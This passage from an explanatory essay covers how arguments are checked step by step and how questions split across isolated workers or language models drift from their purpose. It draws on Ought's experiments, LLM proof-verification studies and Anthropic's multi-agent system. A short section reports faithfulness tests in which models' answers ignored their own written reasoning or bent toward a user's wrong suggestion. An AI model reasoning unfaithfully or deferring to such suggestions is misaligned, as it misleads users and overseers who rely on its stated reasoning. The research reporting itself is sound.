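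Barkallah and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using 200 competition solutions with 1,860 steps. When the model saw a step with only the problem statement, its precision (the share of flagged steps that were really wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that it flagged) were both lower than when it saw the step with the whole solution. With four repeated checks, both figures were between 0.61 and 0.73. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because the benchmark counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and a checker who sees only one step can't know about that mistake.

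Removing the final review also made the method perform worse than a model that simply read the whole solution. Isolated checks were therefore useful in this experiment when the premises were written out first and a reviewer with a wider view then examined the complaints.

The complete method also did better than an ordinary reading on harder material. Expert referees had found 24 errors in 16 research-level proofs. One run of the method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of them, while a model that read each proof as a whole found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Precision was nearly the same (77% and 76%).

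### Premises that nobody wrote down

A list of premises helps only if it is complete, and some premises aren't anywhere in the text. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, ran into this with 21 proofs of research problems. Sun's agent wrote out three things for every step: what the step took from the proof itself, which outside theorems it used, and which trivial facts it relied on. It marked a step as verified only if it could support each outside theorem with a proof or a precise source. These are the average results of three runs:

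| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

The agent rejected every invalid proof, including one that the other three checkers had all accepted because its plausible language hid incorrect mathematics. But it also rejected three valid proofs. One was about a group of symmetries that specialists take to be linear, meaning its members can be written as matrices. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, and the author hadn't stated it, so the agent didn't assume it. When Sun supplied a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, the agent accepted the proof.

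Reading the whole proof more carefully wouldn't have solved this problem, because the convention came from the field and wasn't stated in the proof. The agent made the opposite mistake to the reviewer in the Fermat run, who had silently supplied a missing condition. Checkers will accept some bad steps if they always fill such gaps and reject good ones if they never do.

With 21 proofs, a difference of one or two is weak evidence, and the agent judged 18 correctly, no more than the sentence-by-sentence check did. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when asked to look for flaws, but suspects that the model had seen the proofs or discussions of them in training.

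Outside mathematics, steps leave out more premises. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a model translated each step of an answer into logic, and a solver tested whether the step followed from what came before. If it didn't, the model searched for a supporting premise in the question, the source document or common sense. For example, an answer concluded from "Charlie was born in 2005" that Charlie was at most 18 in 2023. The system added the premise that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year, labelled it as common sense, and accepted the step.

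This search raised the share of answers that passed from 3.3% to 45.2% for logic puzzles, from 2.9% to 25.3% for biomedical questions and from 0.6% to 15.2% for questions about tax law. In the puzzles, passing was a strong sign that the final answer was right. Based on the published figures, 94% of the answers that passed were correct, compared with 61% of those that failed. Passing was a weak sign in biomedicine, where the two rates were 84% and 80%, and in tax law, where they were 87% and 79%.

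The puzzles come with a fixed list of facts and rules, so a missing premise is easier to find than in law and medicine, where the model has to invent more of the premises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the solver can't guarantee that the premises are true or that the translation into logic is faithful. The model they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is far behind current ones, which would probably translate more of the answers successfully.

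### What the full text adds and what it costs

Missing context misled the judges about the activists. A checker who has the full text can avoid this kind of mistake, but only if the checker notices the relevant passage.

Some researchers call a check "local" when it uses more than the step itself but less than the whole argument. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) assumes that one can check a step locally given the problem and all the preceding steps. The checker then has the earlier definitions but will miss any later passage that undermines the step. The input to each check also grows with the argument, so checking the hundredth step means reading the 99 before it.

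More text can also sway a checker. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) compared a model's grades with and without a marking rubric. In the most extreme case, the average grade rose by 6.31 points with the rubric, from nearly zero to full marks. The model called the proof's construction "deeply flawed" without the rubric and "a viable reformulation" with it. Sun describes a similar effect within proofs, where plausible statements elsewhere make a flawed step look better.

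A verdict based on the full text is also harder to reuse. If a checker accepts a step from three named premises, the verdict remains valid until someone changes one of them. If the checker had two hundred pages to draw on, nobody else can tell which pages mattered, so an edit to any of them may require a new check.

Several recent methods therefore give the checker the whole proof but ask it to focus on one part. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a model first checks a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as one check finds a flaw. On 300 graded solutions to Olympiad problems, this raised the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5-mini caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from 92% to 86%.

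Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use one model to look for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. Another model then receives the full problem, the full solution and a single alleged error, and decides whether the error is real and serious. The researchers keep the full text in view because judging parts in isolation can produce false alarms.

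They tuned the system to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, then measured how many invalid ones would still reach a human reviewer. That number was 46% lower on average than with repeated votes on whole solutions. As in Ought's experiment, they chose the rejection thresholds on the same data they used to report results, so the gain may be smaller on new problems.

They also applied their second stage to the modular method of Barkallah and colleagues. When no valid solution could be rejected, repeated votes couldn't reject any invalid ones either. After a checker with the full text had reviewed each complaint, the system rejected 92.6% of the invalid solutions.

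Even if every part of a proof is judged correctly, the parts may not fit together. *VALG* (2026), a system for proving theorems about machine learning, arranges a proof in ordinary language as a graph of claims, but it also examines the theorem as a whole before anyone works out the details. The graph can be consistent even though one lemma shows that an error is small on average and the next needs it to be small in every case. In Lean the two statements would fail to match, but in prose both might be written as "the error is small".

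### An order of work for people who divide an argument

Someone who must send out steps separately can reduce these losses by preparing the material in a particular order. The example of the activists shows what each stage adds.

The judge should first know that the quotations come from a film review, where in the review they appear, and whether the writer is being ironic or figurative. Someone who has read the whole review should write a note explaining this, since only such a reader knows what the quotations leave out.

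The next task is to name the premises. The step from "rich kids" to "high-school activists" relies on the premise that the reviewer means "kids" literally. If this premise is written on a separate line, someone with the review can check it in a minute. The judge of the original step can then assume it instead of guessing, just as a kernel assumes the statement of a lemma.

Ought recommended that checkers write rebuttals in their own words, with references to the text, but hadn't tested this. The rebuttal "The reviewer uses 'kids' as an insult, and one of the activists has finished college" would have combined hints that didn't fit into one quotation. "Nothing here shows what the reviewer was excited about" would have exposed the gap in the tree about the Chinese ban.

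Some evidence suggests that arguments and replies help people judge an answer less than one would hope. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 16 judges excerpts from short stories and up to five minutes with the full passage. Without arguments, the judges chose the correct answer of two 74.8% of the time. With an argument for each answer and a reply to each argument, they were right 72.2% of the time, which isn't a significant difference.

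The writers in that experiment earned a bonus for persuading the judges, whether or not they were defending the right answer. A rebuttal is more useful if it points to a passage that a reader can look up, because its force then doesn't depend on how well it is written.

The next step is to collect several verdicts, with reasons, from checkers who cannot see one another's. Majority voting is a poor way to combine the verdicts when errors are hard to spot. If each of five independent checkers has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it 83% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 16% of the time. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with models, for which majority voting made almost no difference.

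The drawback of listening to every objection is false alarms. If each of the five independently objects to 5% of good steps, about 23% of good steps will draw at least one objection. A single objection therefore justifies rechecking a step but not rejecting it. How much weight an objection deserves depends on the checker. When Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 rejections by GPT-5 that the benchmark counted as wrong, 9 had identified critical errors that the human graders had missed, and only 2 were baseless. Of 20 such rejections by a much smaller model, 18 were baseless.

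Finally, it helps to send disagreements to someone with the full text, together with the specific objection. The objection makes that person's job easier. Nie and colleagues measured how well a model could separate good from bad on research-level proofs, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging particular alleged errors.

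Escalating only disagreements would miss errors that every judge makes because they all lack the same context. If no judge sees the line about the college graduate, all of them may agree that the activists are at school. The person with the full text should therefore also recheck a random sample of the steps that every judge accepted. If all 30 steps in a sample are correct, the error rate among accepted steps is probably below 10%, because with a higher rate, all 30 would be correct less than 5% of the time.

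## Handing out subquestions without changing the question

Factored cognition also requires people to produce answers in pieces. One person splits a question into subquestions, hands them to others who never see the original, and combines their answers. Each subquestion may differ slightly from what is needed to answer the original, and because people write new questions at every split, these differences can accumulate. This gradual departure is called subquestion drift. Judging a finished argument doesn't carry the same risk, because a judge who misreads a step doesn't change what its author wrote.

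### One question, many workers

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a design document from March 2018, builds up the scheme from a single worker, H, who has 15 minutes. Let f(x, n) be a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to workers like H. In the simplest version, one person does everything:

f(x, n) = H(x)

In iteration, workers take turns. Each receives the task, the number of calls left and the previous worker's partial answer. With three workers this is

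f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where the innermost H goes first and "init" is the blank starting point. In recursion, a worker can instead put subquestions to other workers, who can ask subquestions of their own until the calls run out.

Ought illustrates recursion with 351 × 5,019. The worker at the top asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, and gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950. Another worker adds these two numbers and 5,019 to get 1,761,669. The workers below the top don't need to know what the products are for.

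The task x appears in every call of the iterative formula, so every worker in the line sees the original task. In recursion, only the top worker sees it. That is harmless in arithmetic because "300 × 5,019" means the same thing to everyone.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

Suppose a town council asks whether keeping the library open until 8 p.m. instead of 5 p.m. would let people with daytime jobs use it. Ann gets the question and hands part of it to Ben, who delegates to Carla and Dev.

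| Person | Question received | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Would staying open until 8 p.m. let people with daytime jobs use the library? | No, hardly anyone would come |
| Ben | Is there demand for longer library hours? | Not much |
| Carla | Are library users satisfied with the opening hours? | Yes, 92% said so in the last visitor survey |
| Dev | How busy is the library in its last hour? | Quiet, with about six visitors on a weekday |

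Carla and Dev are right, and Ben's conclusion is reasonable given their answers. But people who work until 5 p.m. weren't in the building to fill in a visitor survey or be counted between 4 and 5 p.m., so neither figure is evidence about them. The last hour may be quiet because the people who would like to come are at work.

The trouble began when Ann left out the purpose. Her question about demand is sensible, but it no longer mentions people with daytime jobs. If Ben had known about them, he might have asked for a survey at the railway station.

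Then Carla took "users" to mean people who already use the library, although Ben wanted to know about anyone who might. Ought's document has a milder example, in which someone asks for the size of a football field, gets the area of an American one, and has to ask again about soccer.

An answer can also fit the wording of a question without giving what the asker needs. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) includes the question of how many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a very small frog. The suggested split is to find the volumes of the frog and of one cell, then divide the first by the second. Suppose one worker answers 30, in cubic millimetres, and another answers 1,000, in cubic micrometres. Both could be right, but dividing the bare numbers gives 0.03 cells. A cubic millimetre is a billion cubic micrometres, so the result should be 30 million.

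Anyone would notice that a frog can't have 0.03 cells, but "Hardly anyone would come" looks like a normal answer. Ben, Carla and Dev can't notice the problem because they don't know that the council is asking about people with daytime jobs. Ann knows, but she sees only "Not much" and not the survey behind it. In 2018, Ought warned that failures may go unnoticed even when each worker does their best and makes no locally visible mistake, because "no one can see the big picture".

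### What Ought tried before 2020

Ought's reports describe problems related to "subquestion drift", though the phrase isn't Ought's. The reports don't include a count of the answers that went wrong in this way, and some of the work they cover couldn't have revealed drift.

By July 2018, Ought had run only "informal single-user experiments" with Mosaic, its web app for building trees of questions and answers. Someone who answers their own subquestion still remembers the original question, so these experiments couldn't show what happens when the person answering doesn't know it. Ought planned to test this with about five participants, and thought it should already have done so.

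Ought (2018), an update published that December, reports the first results from groups. In seven one-hour online sessions, seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations used Mosaic together. They mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In all but the last session, a participant generally had 90 seconds for each workspace, the screen that holds one question, its subquestions and any answers so far.

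Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The participants therefore finished only a few of the questions they tried, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. Ought called the sessions exploratory and said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, confirmed that its early experiments were small and used people who knew the research background. Such people probably write clearer subquestions than strangers would.

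In the autumn of 2018 Ought also ran a relay, in which programmers worked one after another on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes and then passed on their notes and code. According to Ought, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, solving four.

It is hard to blame this result on the division of work, because the relays averaged only about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per puzzle. A player working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes, so some relays stopped before one person could have finished. Ought adds that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either.

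The relay was also a case of iteration. Every player could read the original puzzle, so the relay tested whether people can continue a stranger's work, not whether a subquestion keeps its meaning. Reading the notes sometimes took up a player's whole turn. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one puzzle, and a one-line bug was still there at the end. Players did better when someone had left them a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

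The relay is weak evidence for the broad claim that people are bad at dividing intellectual work, since most players were inexperienced and had little time. Some later readers took it as proof of that claim, and said that anyone who has worked in a company should have expected this. Their comparison with companies is a better argument, because a manager who briefs a specialist faces much the same problem as Ann.

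In March 2019 Ought stopped having participants produce answers and had them judge experts' answers instead, the approach it later used for the film reviews. Ought says one reason was that any task complex enough to be interesting needed an extremely large tree of subquestions. Trees of judgements also grew large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for 42 subquestions, and after more than two months the question at the top of the tree still had no answer.

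The same update notes that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, so Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and let them vote. Voting helps with accidental misreadings, but it wouldn't have helped the council, because five people given Carla's question would probably all have looked up the visitor survey.

### Ways to keep the purpose attached

Ann could have avoided the problem by adding a sentence saying that the council wants to know about people with daytime jobs. One such sentence takes little space, but each level adds its own purpose. Ought came to prefer limits on text to limits on time, for example at most 400 characters in and out of each workspace. If each level adds 80 characters of background, five levels use all 400 and leave no room for a question.

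Pointers save space. In Ought's design, a worker who writes "What is [300] × [5019]?" sends a question that reads "What is #1 × #2?". The recipient can open #2 to see the number, or pass it on unopened. A pointer can stand for a text as long as a book, which a worker opens a few sentences at a time. Ann could have used a pointer to attach the council's question to Ben's.

But Ben would have had to open it, and the question "Is there demand for longer library hours?" looks complete without it. Opening pointers also makes answers harder to reuse. Ought wanted to store what workers did and repeat it automatically whenever the same situation came up. If a worker never opened a pointer, the stored action can be reused whatever the pointer contains; otherwise, it can be reused only when the contents are the same.

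Clarifying questions have a similar weakness, because a worker asks one only after noticing an ambiguity. Carla had no reason to doubt what "users" meant. The person who wrote the question may also have left. Ought didn't want workers to gain extra thinking time while they waited for answers, so it favoured splitting one worker's job among several people. Whoever replied to Carla might then have known only what was in Ben's notes.

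As an alternative, Ought proposed a command called "reflect", which gives a worker a pointer to the whole tree of questions. A worker measuring a field could use it to find out which unit the workers further up the tree need. Ought recognised that this might be circular. A large tree is too much for one person to read, so workers would have to study it in pieces, which they may not be able to do unless they can already solve hard problems that way.

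The most direct remedy is to let everyone read more, but as with checking, the work is no longer divided if everyone reads everything.

Another easy habit is to return each answer with its scope. If Carla had written "92% of the people who visited the library last year", and Ben had kept those words, Ann might have noticed that the figure left out people who hadn't visited. Ben might still have shortened the phrase to save space.

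### Language models with a fresh context for each subquestion

A language model can answer each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question or any other text from the conversation. The effect of this isolation is easy to test, because the same model can also answer the subquestion with the full conversation in its context.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step before answering. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered subquestions in a single context. In factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context and then combined the answers.

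They also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they planted a mistake in the reasoning and had the model continue from there. If the final answer rarely changed, the model probably wasn't relying on what it had written. In another test, they added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Final answers that changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
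|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Decomposition in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Decomposition in fresh contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Both kinds of decomposition split the question, so the gap of 3.8 points between them, or about 46 of the 1,200 questions, is a rough estimate of how much isolation lowered accuracy. Badly written subquestions probably caused some of the gap. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write subquestions that made no sense without more context, and sometimes repeat them unchanged after getting no answer. They don't say how many errors this caused.

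Splitting a question worked well when each subquestion made sense on its own. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generated a separate question about when each band formed, then compared the answers, 1996 and 2004. If a subquestion had been "When did they form?", a fresh context would not have shown which band "they" referred to.

Isolation also greatly reduced the influence of a user's wrong suggestion, because the model answered the subquestions without seeing it. This complicates the advice to pass on the purpose. If Ann tells Ben why the council is asking and mentions that the mayor considers longer hours a waste of money, Ben may look for figures that support the mayor's view. Ann should therefore tell Ben what the answer is for, but not what anyone hopes it will be.

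A model can also answer every subquestion correctly and then fail to combine the answers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 result by Press and colleagues in which a model got about 40% of questions wrong even when it had answered all of their subquestions correctly.

### Repairing a bad split

Reppert and colleagues at Ought debugged bad splits. They started with a simple division of a task, compared the results with known correct answers, traced each wrong answer to the piece that caused it, fixed that piece and repeated the process. Their best method raised accuracy from 38% to 69% on questions about research papers in language processing.

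Another task was to extract from medical papers which experiments the researchers ran, which groups of patients (arms) each experiment had, and how well the patients in each arm kept to the treatment (adherence). The original program picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and asked a model to answer from that paragraph alone. Its most common error on adherence was to say that the paper didn't mention it. In all 51 such cases, the model was right that the chosen paragraph didn't mention adherence, but the paper mentioned it elsewhere.

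Choosing better paragraphs solved part of the problem. The remaining errors had two main causes. Sometimes the chosen paragraphs made sense only with the surrounding text. More often, the model lacked information about what kind of answer the researchers wanted. It might report that adherence was "generally good" without giving the figures, which answers the question as worded but is little use to someone assessing the trial.

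The researchers tried a separate remedy for each cause, adding explanations in square brackets to the paragraphs or showing the model examples of good answers.

| Method | Experiments | Arms | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Better choice of paragraphs | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| Better choice, with added explanations | 65% | 75% | 54% |
| Better choice, with examples of good answers | 70% | 86% | 70% |

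Reppert and colleagues compare the added explanations with the original program, which makes the explanations look helpful or at least harmless. Comparing them with the second row is fairer because both methods chose paragraphs in the same way. By that comparison, the explanations improved the results for experiments but made those for arms slightly worse and those for adherence clearly worse. The researchers say that most passages about adherence were already self-contained, so the additions mainly introduced noise. Examples of good answers improved all three results. Showing a worker examples of useful answers may therefore be a better use of limited space than adding background.

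Each repair began with a correct answer to compare against. The council, like anyone with a new question, has no such answer, so it would have to test its way of splitting questions on similar, already solved cases. The models in both 2023 papers are also far behind current ones, which write better subquestions and can read whole papers at once.

### Agent teams with vague instructions

A more capable model can still give a vague instruction. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent divides a user's question among subagents, which search the web in parallel and report back. At first the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

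Each interpreted the instruction reasonably, and none could see what the others were doing. Anthropic concluded that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. The objective supplies the purpose that Ann left out, and an output format can prevent the mismatched units in the frog example. The boundaries stop subagents from duplicating work, and only the lead agent can set them, because it knows all the tasks.

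Even a well-briefed subagent may discover that its task was the wrong one. In the 2025 system, the lead agent waited for a group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked. It could then read their findings and send out more subagents, which gave it a chance to fix a bad split, but only after the first group had done its work. The lead agent could also lose track of the purpose, because the system would cut off its context beyond 200,000 tokens, so it saved its plan to a separate memory.

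With Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, the system did 90.2% better on Anthropic's internal test than Opus 4 alone. It was strongest on broad searches, such as finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. That search is easy to split by company because "Who is on the board of this company?" means the same thing whatever the list is for.

Some of the gain may have come from doing more work. The team of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a typical single agent used four times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic advised against using such teams for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and at the time it thought most programming was less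 suitable than research. It doesn't report how often vague instructions led to a wrong final answer.

Much larger teams have worked well since then. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem also duplicated work in their early attempts, but succeeded once they shared a graph of statements. The statements were written in Lean, which gave the agents a safeguard that a research team doesn't have.

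### When the subquestion is a formal statement

An agent who delegates part of a Lean proof sends an exact statement, and the kernel checks the returned proof against that statement. In the library example, Carla established a fact about last year's visitors, Ann needed a claim about people with daytime jobs, and nobody compared the two.

An exact statement can still be a bad choice of subgoal. Suppose an agent has to prove that n² + n is even for every natural number n, and considers three subgoals:

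- One of n and n + 1 is even. This is true and useful, because n² + n = n(n + 1).
- n² + n is a multiple of 4. This would be enough, but it is false, since n = 1 gives 2.
- n² + n ≥ 2n. This is true and easy to prove, but it doesn't help.

An agent who receives only the inequality can't tell that it is useless, just as Carla couldn't tell that the visitor survey was irrelevant. The kernel will accept a correct proof of it, and the work will be wasted. But when the first agent tries to finish the main proof, the inequality won't fill the gap, and the goal will stay open until someone finds a better subgoal. Ann, by contrast, can write "No" under the council's question as soon as Ben replies.
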